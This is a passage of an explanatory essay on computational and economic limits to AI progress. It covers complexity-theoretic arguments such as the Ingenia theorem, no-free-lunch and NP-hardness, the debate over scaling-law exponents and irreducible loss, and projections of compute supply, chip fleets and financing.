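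Van Rooij and colleagues defend the wider conclusion by arguing that real engineers face a harder task than Ingenia's, because they have imperfect data and higher standards. If so, the theorem gives a lower bound on the real difficulty. Guerzhoy answers that Ingenia's task is easier in these ways but may be harder in another, because the method must work on distributions that no human produces.

He also discusses a defence that he finds in the paper and in a social-media post by van Rooij: the distribution in the proof isn't completely arbitrary, because an efficient program must be able to generate the examples. But this restriction excludes very little. For example, a program could combine each input with a secret key, scramble the result with a cryptographic hash function, and use one bit of the output as the label. This program can generate examples quickly, but nobody knows how to predict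 the labels without the key.

Guerzhoy describes three obstacles to repairing the proof:

1. It needs a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure. Chess players, for instance, follow the rules of chess, and people rarely write strings of random characters. A proof would have to show that learning is still hard given this structure.
2. It might use only a part of human behaviour that is hard to learn, such as carrying out arbitrary algorithms. But people have limited working memory and often need pen and paper for this. If the data include what they write down, learning may become easier. If the data leave it out, the task may become impossible for an uninteresting reason, as when a learner has to predict coded messages without seeing the key.
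3. It has to take account of inductive bias, which is a learner's preference for some rules over others before it sees any data. A method with a suitable bias might learn human behaviour quickly even if an unguided search would take too long.

Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved the opposite. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable, and accepts that researchers may never find a suitable bias. His reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem.

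Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that nobody can call human-level AI inevitable without proving that a tractable way to build it exists. That is fair to ask of anyone who claims certainty. But most forecasts only claim that something is likely, and evidence can support them without a proof. Similarly, an airline can expect its scheduling software to work tomorrow without a proof that it works on every possible schedule.

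*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) argues from the existence of people. A physical process on Earth produced organisms that use language, so if no physical process could do this tractably, either P equals NP or an exponentially unlikely event took place. However, this argument also moves from a general problem to one instance. Evolution produced one kind of language user, and an intractable problem can have easy instances. Evolution's success also doesn't show that this instance took little computation. *10 quick takes about AGI* treats evolution as an upper limit on how hard it is to discover algorithms for reasoning, but a commenter on the post objects that evolution had an enormous amount of computation to work with.

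### No free lunch

People often cite the no-free-lunch theorems as another general limit on learning. Under these theorems, no learner is better than any other on average over all possible problems. Suppose three switches control a lamp in an unknown way. The switches have eight settings, and a learner has seen what the lamp does in six of them. In the remaining two settings, the lamp could be on in both, off in both, on only in the first or on only in the second. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both settings right in one of these four cases, one right in two cases and neither right in one, so it averages one out of two, the same as guessing.

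This average gives equal weight to all 256 ways the lamp could depend on the switches. Now suppose the learner considers only the five rules of the form "the lamp is on when at least $t$ switches are on". If one example shows the lamp off with one switch on, and another shows it on with two switches on, then $t$ must be 2, and the learner knows the answer for all eight settings. If the true rule has a different form, the same bias leads to wrong predictions.

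Convolutional neural networks, the type that first succeeded on ImageNet, have a bias that suits photographs. They apply the same small pattern detectors at every position, so what they learn about an ear in one corner of an image also helps them recognise ears elsewhere. Researchers believe this makes them easy to train on natural images, but it would not help them learn labels generated by a hash function.

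A learner with the most extreme bias ignores its data and always outputs the same program. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that some program produces human-like behaviour, so a learner that always outputs that program would succeed with almost no computation, though nobody knows how to write it. A proof of NP-hardness therefore has to concern a whole family of learning problems, because the answer to any single problem could be built into the learner.

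The no-free-lunch theorems and the Ingenia Theorem also concern different resources, data and computation respectively. In the lamp example without a bias, the data don't contain enough information to settle the answer, so more compute wouldn't help. In case 1 of Perfect-vs-Chance, a number of examples roughly proportional to $k$ is enough to identify a program that is nearly always right, and the difficulty is the computation needed to find it.

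### Does NP-hardness limit intelligence in general?

Sceptics have also made a broader argument that doesn't depend on how an AI learns. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, Adams (2026) argues that any artificial mind, however clever, faces NP-hard problems, just as people do. He finds this reassuring because he thinks it means no AI can have the godlike powers that some safety researchers fear.

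*Complexity no Bar to AI* sets out and disputes each premise of an earlier version of the argument, by Naam. According to that version, most tasks an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard or harder, so it can solve them only at small sizes. The best agent would therefore solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals, gain only slightly more from doing so, and have only a slightly greater long-run effect.

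NP-hardness concerns the worst case, but users care more about the inputs they have. Suppose a method takes $2^n$ steps on one input in a million and $n^2$ steps on all the others. Its worst-case time is exponential, but if someone runs it on a thousand randomly chosen inputs of size 100, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that none takes more than 10,000 steps.

Practical SAT problems can often be solved quickly despite having a huge number of possible assignments. The essay cites a planning program from 2012 that translated a satellite-scheduling task into a SAT problem with 19.89 million variables and 69.99 million rules. The number of possible assignments has nearly six million digits. The program found a solution in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation, and never had to undo a choice. The problem had enough structure for a good method to exploit, even though it wasn't a 2-SAT instance.

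An agent does not always need an exact answer. The near-optimal travelling-salesman tours are one example, and chemists use approximations because exact quantum calculations take too long. An agent can also change the problem. A warehouse robot that is bad at recognising its surroundings can follow lines or barcodes on the floor.

Complexity classes also ignore constant factors, so two agents whose computing time grows at the same rate can still differ greatly in speed. This is a weak objection for exponential problems, because if a problem of size $n$ takes $2^n$ steps, an agent that is a million times faster can increase $n$ by only about 20 in the same time. Better methods or approximations help more with these problems.

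Even a small advantage can have large effects, especially in competition. The essay compares the chess program Komodo, rated 3358 in 2016, with Magnus Carlsen, whose peak rating was 2882. The rating formula gives the program an expected score of 94 per cent per game. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win a five-game match about 99.8 per cent of the time. Programs also play Go far better than people without solving the general problem of deciding who wins from an arbitrary position on a board of any size, which is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

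Still, many practical problems are hard for principled reasons, and we shouldn't expect clever methods to make them all easy. Working out the exact result of perfect play from a random Go position may be beyond a computer the size of a galaxy. Small errors grow quickly in chaotic systems, so an AI may never be able to predict in detail how the world will respond to a political decision. Hard instances can also arise without anyone designing them. In random SAT problems whose rules contain three statements each, the hardest instances for known methods have about 4.3 rules per variable. These examples are evidence against an all-powerful AI, but they don't rule out an AI that does much better than people, who face the same problems.

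Cryptography relies on problems that are hard in the typical case. A code would be useless if only one key in a million were hard to guess, so its designers need almost every randomly chosen key to be secure. A proof that P differs from NP would not guarantee this, because it would show only that hard instances exist. Good codes have held up in practice. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) describes AI as delivering most of the benefits people expected from P = NP, while cryptographic codes remain unbreakable.

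Adams suggests building obstacles for AI out of hard problems, as cryptographers do to stop eavesdroppers. Such an obstacle works only if the AI can't bypass it. According to *Complexity no Bar to AI*, documents leaked by Edward Snowden show how the US National Security Agency obtained protected information without any breakthrough in mathematics. It intercepted computers in the post to install bugs, stole encryption keys, and tapped cables carrying unencrypted data between data centres.

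## Do small scaling exponents mean that progress must stop?

Training finds useful weights in practice, so researchers can measure how quickly models improve with more training compute. Prediction error falls according to scaling laws with small exponents, so even a modest reduction takes many times more compute. Some scientists have concluded that this way of building AI is unsustainable, while others take the same scaling laws as evidence that it faces no obstacles.

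### Two fitted laws

Scaling laws for language models usually concern the loss in predicting the next token. If a model gives the token that comes next a probability $p$, its loss on that token is $-\ln p$, which is 0.69 for a probability of 50 per cent and 2.3 for 10 per cent. Researchers average the loss over a large body of text the model hasn't seen.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted power laws to the losses of models trained at OpenAI. For training compute $C$, they found

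$$L \propto C^{-0.05}.$$

This formula has no constant term, so it predicts that loss approaches zero as compute grows. But even a perfect predictor has some loss on real text, because nobody can be sure which word follows "My sister's name is".

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added the missing constant. Their formula, often called the Chinchilla law after a model they trained, is

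$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model and its dataset become. The other two terms make up the reducible loss. The first comes from the limited size of the model and the second from the limited data. $A$ and $B$ set how large these terms are, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how quickly they shrink. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered precise values from the source files of Hoffmann's paper: $E = 1.6934$, $A = 406.4$, $\alpha = 0.3392$, $B = 410.7$ and $\beta = 0.2849$.

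Training takes about $C = 6ND$ FLOP, so on a fixed budget a larger model has to make do with less data. To find the best split, we substitute $D = C/(6N)$ and set the derivative of the loss with respect to $N$ to zero, which gives

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Solving this for $N$ and $D$ gives $N \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$ and $D \propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$. Both reducible terms then shrink at the same rate, and

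$$L - E \propto C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

With Hoffmann's values, the exponent is 0.155.

### A million times the compute

In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), Toby Ord calculates from Kaplan's exponent of 0.05 that halving the loss takes $2^{1/0.05} = 2^{20}$ times the compute, or about a million times. This matches OpenAI's own graph, where the loss falls from 6 to 3 as compute rises by a factor of a million. If we define accuracy as one divided by the loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Ord notes that this growth is polynomial, and so tractable in the usual sense, but that the powers computer scientists meet in practice are rarely above 3.

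Ord doesn't conclude that progress must stop. He thinks AI companies were right to be impressed by the scaling laws, because they had plenty of room to increase spending and the possible benefits were enormous. He also suggests that the economic value of models may grow much faster than their technical quality.

Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, are more pessimistic. They take 0.1 as a generous value for the exponents Kaplan and colleagues found, so a tenfold cut in error takes $10^{10}$ times the resources. Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a quantity from random samples, has an exponent of 1/2, so it needs only 100 times as many samples for the same improvement. Scientists already regard that as slow. In a follow-up, *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) calculate that halving the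 loss takes $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times the resources.

Despite the title of the first paper, neither paper identifies a level of performance that LLMs can't exceed. Coveney and Succi define a wall as the point where the exponent changes sign, so that more resources make the results worse, and describe LLM scaling as "wall-free, for now". Their example of a real wall comes from computing a derivative numerically with smaller and smaller steps. The error shrinks until rounding errors take over, at a step of about $10^{-3}$ in single precision and $10^{-6}$ in double precision, so storing more digits moves the wall.

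### Halving what is left to learn

The calculations above estimate the compute needed to halve the total loss. According to Hoffmann's formula, no amount of compute can halve a total loss of 3, because 1.5 is less than $E$. If $E$ is the true unpredictability of the text, even a perfect model couldn't reach 1.5. It is more useful to calculate the compute needed to halve the reducible loss, which is the part a model can still learn to avoid.

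With a compute exponent of 0.155, halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) reports that the data exponent rose from 0.28 to 0.37 when Besiroglu and colleagues refitted Hoffmann's data. If the parameter exponent $\alpha$ stays at about 0.34, the higher data exponent reduces the compute needed to about 50 times.

Other researchers have found smaller exponents even with a floor in the formula. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian and colleagues obtained about 0.1, which brings the required increase in compute back to roughly 1,000 times. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) shows how much the floor matters by fitting the same data with and without one. The fit with a floor is much closer to the measurements.

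| Fit | Loss to be halved | Exponent | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | total | 0.05 | 1,000,000 times |
| *Logarithmic-time Schedules*, no floor | total | 0.067 | 31,000 times |
| Coveney and Succi, reference value | total | 0.1 | 1,024 times |
| Porian and colleagues | reducible | 0.1 | about 1,000 times |
| *Logarithmic-time Schedules*, with floor | reducible | 0.120 | 320 times |
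| Hoffmann and colleagues | reducible | 0.155 | 90 times |
| The same, with the refitted data exponent | reducible | 0.177 | 50 times |

Halving the reducible loss takes 50 to 90 times the compute, which is far less than a million times but still a large increase. Ten halvings would leave about a thousandth of the reducible loss and take between $10^{17}$ and $10^{20}$ times the compute.

### The dispute over the floor

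Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, proposed an explanation of why loss falls as a power of model size. According to Succi and colleagues, the paper also argues that the small published exponents are biased because the fits leave out the floor below which loss cannot fall. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found that this omission can easily make an exponent look less than half its real size.

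Succi and colleagues reply that the floor doesn't make scaling any more sustainable. They use a running exponent, which is the percentage fall in total loss for each 1 per cent increase in resources. If the loss is $L = E + KC^{-g}$, the running exponent is

$$-\frac{C}{L}\frac{dL}{dC} = g\,\frac{L-E}{L}.$$

The running exponent equals the ordinary exponent $g$ multiplied by the reducible share of the loss. They show that when $g$ is 1/3, even a small irreducible loss soon brings the running exponent below 0.1. They conclude that the Chinchilla exponent is irrelevant to models trained on large datasets.

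The arithmetic is right, but the running exponent mostly measures how much of the loss is irreducible. The table below shows this exponent for Hoffmann's formula at the best split between model size and data. The larger compute budgets are far beyond those in Hoffmann's experiments, so the figures illustrate the formula and are not a forecast.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Total loss | Running exponent |
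|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{22}$ | 0.42 | 2.11 | 0.031 |
| $10^{24}$ | 0.21 | 1.90 | 0.017 |
| $10^{26}$ | 0.10 | 1.79 | 0.009 |
| $10^{28}$ | 0.05 | 1.74 | 0.004 |

Every hundredfold increase in compute halves the reducible loss, so the model keeps learning at the same rate. Yet the running exponent falls towards zero, and for a perfect model it would be zero. So we can't tell from a small running exponent whether a model is learning slowly or has little left to learn.

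Suppose, for example, that a program estimates the chance of heads from past tosses of a fair coin. After 1,000 tosses, its average loss is about 0.0005 above the floor of 0.69, and doubling the number of tosses halves that excess, which is very fast learning. But its running exponent is about 0.0007. The program has almost nothing left to learn, and its loss can't be halved because it can't fall below the floor. Someone who took 0.0007 for a fixed exponent would instead calculate that halving the loss takes more than $10^{400}$ times as many tosses.

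The floor also explains why Hoffmann's curve of loss against compute isn't a straight line on logarithmic axes. Total loss bends in this way whenever there is a floor, even if the reducible loss follows a perfect power law, so the bend doesn't show that scaling is even worse than a power law, as Ord infers.

Succi and colleagues' deeper objection is that the error of a sound numerical method should approach zero, so a floor normally suggests a flaw in the method. But a language model's target is a set of probabilities. A forecaster who gives a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of heads has made no error but still has a loss of 0.69 per toss. The reducible loss is the counterpart of numerical error, and it does approach zero in Hoffmann's formula.

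They also offer a theoretical reason to expect small exponents, based on work by Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan. Suppose a model learns a smooth function of $d$ variables by dividing the space into $N$ cubes and fitting a linear function in each. The cubes have sides of length $N^{-1/d}$, and the squared error is proportional to the fourth power of that length, so it falls as $N^{-4/d}$. For language data, $d$ is the number of variables needed to describe where the data lie, which Succi and colleagues put at about 100. They conclude that any dataset with $d$ above 40 must have an exponent below 0.1. However, they introduce $4/d$ as a lower bound on the exponent, and a lower bound can't show that the exponent is small. With $d = 100$ the formula gives 0.04, while Hoffmann and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.34 for model size on the reducible loss, which is the quantity the argument is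 about.

The size of the floor is uncertain, because researchers infer it by extending a curve. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fits Hoffmann's formula and reports floors of 1.86 for models trained on Wikipedia and 1.37 for models trained on Cosmopedia, another text dataset. A fitted floor may also be higher than the true unpredictability of the text, for example if the models can't read far enough back. Part of the "irreducible" loss is then irreducible only for that class of models.

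### Diminishing returns without a ceiling

To reduce the reducible loss to a target $\varepsilon$, a developer needs

$$C = \left(\frac{K}{\varepsilon}\right)^{1/g}$$

The compute needed to reduce the reducible loss to $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^{-1/g}$, where $1/g$ is about 6.5 with Hoffmann's values. It grows quickly as $\varepsilon$ shrinks but is finite for every $\varepsilon$ above zero, so, as with schoolbook multiplication, the growth in compute alone doesn't set a limit. Progress would stop short of the irreducible loss only if the reducible loss leveled off before it reached zero.

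Hoffmann's formula does imply limits for narrower classes of models. A model with 70 billion weights has a size term of 0.085, so its loss can't fall below about 1.78, however much data it is trained on. If developers have only 1.4 trillion training tokens and use each once, the loss can't fall below about 1.84, however large the model is. Developers can get past the first limit by building a larger model and past the second by finding more data.

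### Could a different model have a larger exponent?

The resources needed for further progress depend heavily on the exponent, so it matters what determines the exponent. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) derive the data exponent from two measurable properties of text.

One is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with distance. They find that it falls as $n^{-\beta}$ for tokens $n$ places apart (this $\beta$ is unrelated to Hoffmann's). In a dataset of $P$ tokens, random noise in such links is about $P^{-1/2}$, so a model can detect them only up to a distance of

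$$n^{*} \propto P^{1/(2\beta)}.$$

The other property is how much easier the next token becomes to predict when more of the preceding text is available. With $n$ tokens of context, the remaining uncertainty exceeds its long-run limit by an amount proportional to $n^{-\gamma}$. If the model quickly learns to use everything within the distance $n^{*}$, its excess loss falls as

$$P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}.$$

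For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they measured $\gamma = 0.325$ and $\beta = 0.88$. Doubling the useful context therefore takes about 3.4 times as much data and cuts the excess loss by about 20 per cent. The predicted exponent is 0.185 for TinyStories and 0.141 for Wikipedia articles. Both agree with the losses of small transformers they trained from scratch. At these exponents, halving the excess loss takes about 42 times as much data for TinyStories and 136 times as much for Wikipedia.

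Cagnetta and colleagues write that their work seems to show "a fundamental limit" set by the statistics of the data. The limit is on the rate of learning, since the excess loss still approaches zero, and it also depends on the architecture. On simple artificial languages, convolutional networks can learn from less data than the theory allows, and the researchers suggest that undiscovered architectures might have larger exponents on real text. They tested the theory only where the useful context was a few tens of tokens, so it may not hold for today's largest models.

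Liu and Gore think the exponents come mainly from the model. They divide the reducible loss into three terms. One falls as the inverse cube root of the amount of training, and the other two fall in inverse proportion to the network's width and depth, respectively. The cube root comes from softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. As the model's predictions approach certainty, softmax weakens the signals that correct the model's weights. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) attributes the slow progress late in training mainly to attention, which also uses softmax.

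Doubling both width and depth multiplies the number of weights by eight and halves the two loss terms for size, so the exponent for model size is also 1/3. At the best split between size and data, the exponent for compute is 1/6, so halving the reducible loss takes 64 times the compute. Liu and Gore found that these values fit several families of models, although they present the general theory as a hypothesis that needs more testing. If they are right, most changes to an architecture will change only the coefficients, not the exponents. Such changes can still be valuable, since halving the coefficient of the compute law cuts the compute needed to reach a given reducible loss by a factor of 64.

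The two theories disagree about real text, but Liu and Gore suggest that each may describe a different stage of training. Early in training, predictions are vague and the exponents depend on the data. Later, the one-third law applies. Barkeshli and colleagues provide evidence that small exponents aren't a fixed property of transformers. They trained two-layer transformers to predict random walks on a network of about 8,000 points. Neither the network nor the walks had any power-law pattern, yet the loss followed power laws, with exponents of about 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. Halving the reducible loss on this simple task required only about twice as many weights or 2.5 times as much data.

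### What a lower loss means for a task

Loss does not directly measure what people use language models for. Coveney and Succi acknowledge this, calling loss a "pseudo-metric" and noting that a slightly wrong guess at the next word often doesn't matter. They add that loss is an even weaker guide to reasoning models, which developers train further after the stage that scaling laws describe.

A small reduction in loss can greatly improve a model's performance on a task. Suppose a correct solution has 200 tokens and the model's average loss on them is 0.02. The model then writes exactly this solution with probability $e^{-200 \times 0.02}$, or 1.8 per cent. If the loss on these tokens falls to 0.01, the probability rises to 13.5 per cent, and at 0.005 it is 37 per cent. If such tokens make up 1 per cent of the test text, the drop from 0.02 to 0.01 lowers the overall loss by only 0.0001. The overall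 loss can also fall by much more than that with no improvement on these tokens, for instance because the model has learned more people's names.

Ord notes that GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. By Kaplan's law, each step would cut the total loss by only 19 per cent, and by Hoffmann's it would roughly halve the reducible loss. Ord also says that each step brought a very perceptible leap in quality. He presents the 70-fold increases as a sign of poor returns, which is fair if returns are measured against compute, but the leaps in quality show that a small percentage change in loss can matter a great deal to users.

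van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, measured how task performance changes with compute. They tested Delphi, a series of language models trained with between $3 \times 10^{18}$ and $10^{23}$ FLOP, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy stayed near zero up to about $10^{22}$ FLOP, then reached 25.9 per cent at $10^{23}$. In Hoffmann's formula, the same tenfold increase in compute lowers the total loss by about 6 per cent, although Delphi is a different family of models and the comparison is rough. A standard curve fitted to the accuracy of models up to $10^{22}$ FLOP underestimated the largest model by 12 percentage points.

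The smaller models had been improving, but the test was too hard to show it. When van Adrichem and colleagues added worked solutions with half the words hidden, every model trained with at least $9 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP scored above 7 per cent. They also gave models varying amounts of help from a stronger model and fitted a single formula to compute and help. Fitted only to models trained with up to $10^{20}$ FLOP, the formula predicted the largest model's unaided score to within 3 points. So an apparently sudden gain can be predictable, but predicting this one required measurements of the task itself. Other tasks can respond differently to the same fall in loss, and some may have limits on reliability that scale can't remove, as Majumdar argues in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026).

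### "No wall" is not a guarantee

The gap between loss and capability is equally a problem for optimists. Succi and colleagues describe how the finding that loss keeps falling became the slogan "no wall", which companies use to justify ever larger models. In their terminology, the slogan means only that the exponent is positive. A curve that levels off at a floor has a positive exponent throughout, so "no wall" in this sense doesn't even rule out a limit. A developer who had watched only the loss of the smaller Delphi models could not have predicted at what scale the models would start solving school mathematics problems, or whether they ever would.

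A fitted law can also fail outside the range of the data. Kaplan's law must fail at some scale, because it eventually predicts a loss below the unpredictability of the text. The advice on model size that came with it didn't last either. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules*, correcting for several details of the experiments changes the best growth of model size with compute $C$ from $C^{0.88}$ to $C^{0.50}$. With ten times the compute, a developer would build a model 7.6 times as large under the first rule and 3.2 times as large under the second.

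Hoffmann's formula has similar problems. Barkeshli and colleagues find that it often fits much worse than other methods and has little theoretical support. In a comparison of formulas in *Skaling* (2026), the Hoffmann formula's error on one large set of models was about three times as high for distant extrapolations as for predictions within the fitted range. The fitted constants also depend on which models are trained. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, the fitted value of $A$ for Wikipedia was 4.26 million with one selection of model sizes and data quantities but 239 with another. *Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD* (2025) notes that in a simplified model of learning, the exponent measured at a given amount of compute keeps changing well beyond any practical scale. A straight line over six orders of magnitude is good evidence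 about the next one or two, but much weaker evidence about the ten over which Coveney and Succi extrapolate.

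## Will the compute required outrun the compute available?

Rising compute requirements halt progress only if they outrun the supply of compute. If supply keeps growing, we can estimate how long it will take to meet a given requirement and how much it will cost.

### From a growth factor to a date

Ord's factor of 70 per GPT generation comes from his estimates for Forethought of the compute that trained GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, which were about $4 \times 10^{21}$, $3 \times 10^{23}$ and $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Suppose the next step also takes 70 times the compute. Developers' physical compute grows by a factor $g$ each year, and better algorithms divide the compute needed by $a$ each year. Effective compute, which combines the two, grows by $ga$ a year, so a step that needs $F$ times as much takes

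$$t = \frac{\ln F}{\ln(ga)}$$

years. The physical compute for the training run grows by $g^t$ in that time. Its cost grows more slowly, because chips improve. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a newsletter from a research organisation that tracks AI trends, AI chips have historically become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year. The cost therefore grows by $(g/1.3)^t$.

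| Growth in physical compute, per year | Efficiency gain, per year | Time for the step | Physical compute for the run | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | none | 2.6 years | 70 times | 35 times |
| 5 times | 3 times | 1.6 years | 12.5 times | 8 times |
| 1.5 times | 3 times | 2.8 years | 3.1 times | 1.5 times |
| none | 3 times | 3.9 years | unchanged | 0.4 times |

If a training run costs $1 billion today, the next step costs $35 billion in the first row and $1.5 billion in the third. Slower hardware growth delays the step by about 15 months compared with the second row but makes it much cheaper. Even in the last row, where physical compute stops growing, the step takes less than four years.

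These times are optimistic in one respect, because Ord's factor of 70 counts only physical compute, and algorithms also improved between GPT-3 and GPT-4. With algorithmic progress of 3 times a year over 2.8 years, the two models were about 1,500 times apart in effective compute. If that progress continues, another step of that size takes 2.7 years when physical compute grows 5 times a year and 4.9 years when it grows 1.5 times a year. "The next GPT-sized jump" can therefore mean a factor of either 70 or 1,500.

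Ord has a more basic objection to counting efficiency gains. He points out that they leave the exponent of the scaling law alone and only lower the constant in front, which computer scientists don't regard as great progress on a hard problem. That is a fair description of one year's gain. But a constant that falls to a third every year falls to about a 59,000th in ten years. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, works this out for a developer whose yearly budget of physical resources stays fixed while efficiency doubles $\beta$ times a year. If compute accumulates from year to year, the reducible loss after $t$ years is

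$$X(t) = \left(1 + \frac{2^{\beta t}-1}{\beta \ln 2}\right)^{-\kappa}$$

times its starting value, where $\kappa$ is the scaling exponent for compute. Lu uses a low exponent of 0.063. After ten years, 86 per cent of the reducible loss then remains if efficiency never improves, 75 per cent if it doubles every two years, and 50 per cent if it triples every year. The exponent is the same in all three cases.

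### Chips, power and money

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of 4 to 6. The largest run it knows of is xAI's Grok 4, which used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. That is 25 times the compute used to train GPT-4, so no publicly known run has yet reached 70 times GPT-4's compute. Companies have disclosed little about their training runs since early 2025, which makes recent growth uncertain.

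The chips for such a run exist. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 performs at most about $10^{15}$ operations a second, and training might use 40 per cent of that. A run 70 times the size of GPT-4's would occupy about a quarter of OpenAI's chips for three months. The next step, a run 4,900 times the size of GPT-4's, would need 18 times OpenAI's fleet for the same period. If the fleet kept quadrupling each year, as it did in 2024 and 2025, a quarter of it would be enough by early 2029.

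Developers also need chips to serve customers and run experiments. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says that a model 100 times larger every two years would require computing capacity to grow tenfold each year, which he considers unrealistic. A 100-fold increase every three years would require capacity to grow 4.6-fold each year, close to OpenAI's recent rate.

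The leading companies can't grow at this rate indefinitely, because they have been outgrowing the rest of the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. It calculates that if their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, a 20 per cent share would become about 80 per cent within five years. Supply has since grown more slowly, and a November 2026 summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in the world's compute capacity at 2.6 times in a year. At that rate, a 20 per cent share at the end of 2025 would reach 80 per cent in early 2029.

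After that, their growth depends on how many chips the world makes. Epoch AI estimates that for the quadrupling to continue, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps a trillion dollars in 2027. It thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

But if spending stays flat after a year in which the world's stock of AI chips has tripled, and chips still improve by 30 per cent a year, the stock grows by a factor of 1.9 in the next year, 1.6 in the year after and 1.5 in the third, ignoring chips that wear out. The third row of the first table therefore approximates what happens when spending levels off.

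Money doesn't seem to be the immediate constraint. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines how Anthropic announced a 50-billion-dollar building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was less than 9 billion dollars. Lenders have since committed nearly that amount. The largest part, 34.5 billion dollars, pays for Google-designed chips that Anthropic leases for five years. Broadcom supplies the chips and covers much of the loss if Anthropic stops paying. Investors accepted 5.75 per cent interest on most of the protected debt and asked for 8.5 per cent on the unprotected part.

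There are also signs of financial strain. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that the capital spending of five large cloud companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter of 2026. It also puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at 38 billion dollars. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and forecasts a "low double-digit" number for 2027. Ten more gigawatts would cost nearly 400 billion dollars up front, although cloud companies pay most of that and recover it through rent.

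A gigawatt-scale data centre also takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, so a cut in investment today would reduce capacity mainly from 2028 on. Demand exceeds supply. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that the cost of computing is falling quickly but usage is rising faster, so total spending is rising. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026.

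### How fast do algorithms improve?

Ord takes the threefold yearly efficiency gain from earlier work by Epoch AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models and benchmarks on a common scale, compares the compute used for models of similar ability, and finds a rate consistent with earlier estimates. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that the price of a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. After allowing for competition and cheaper hardware, they attributed a factor of about 3 a year to algorithms.

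In December 2025, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, published a much higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. With physical compute growing 1.5 times a year, a 70-fold step takes 3.9 years if efficiency doubles annually, 2.8 years if it triples, and 11 months if it improves 60-fold.

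These figures measure different things, however. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match what an earlier model could do. Developers can achieve it through distillation, training a small model on the output of a larger one. Distillation requires the larger model to exist, so it is less help to the first developer who tries to surpass that model. A figure of 60 for catch-up therefore can't simply replace the 3 in a calculation about the frontier. Prices are an even less direct measure, since they also depend on profit margins.

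### A forecast from 2020

*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, a 2020 paper by Neil Thompson and colleagues, projects how much computation further progress would need. They collected results from more than a thousand papers and fitted curves for how much computation it took to lower the error on several benchmarks. On ImageNet, the best error rate was 11.5 per cent, at an estimated cost of about a million dollars. Even on the more favourable of their two curves, reaching 5 per cent would cost about 100 billion dollars. They concluded that progress along current lines was becoming economically, technically and environmentally unsustainable, and that further progress would need much more efficient methods.

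In 2022, Google's CoCa model reached an error rate of 9 per cent. A power law fitted to the two projected costs predicts a cost of about 30 million dollars for that result. Google trained the model for five days on 2,048 of its own chips. That is about 246,000 chip-hours, which would cost less than a million dollars at list price. Cheaper hardware explains some of the difference. CoCa also used a different design and learned from captioned images as well as labelled ones, so the curve didn't describe this kind of progress.

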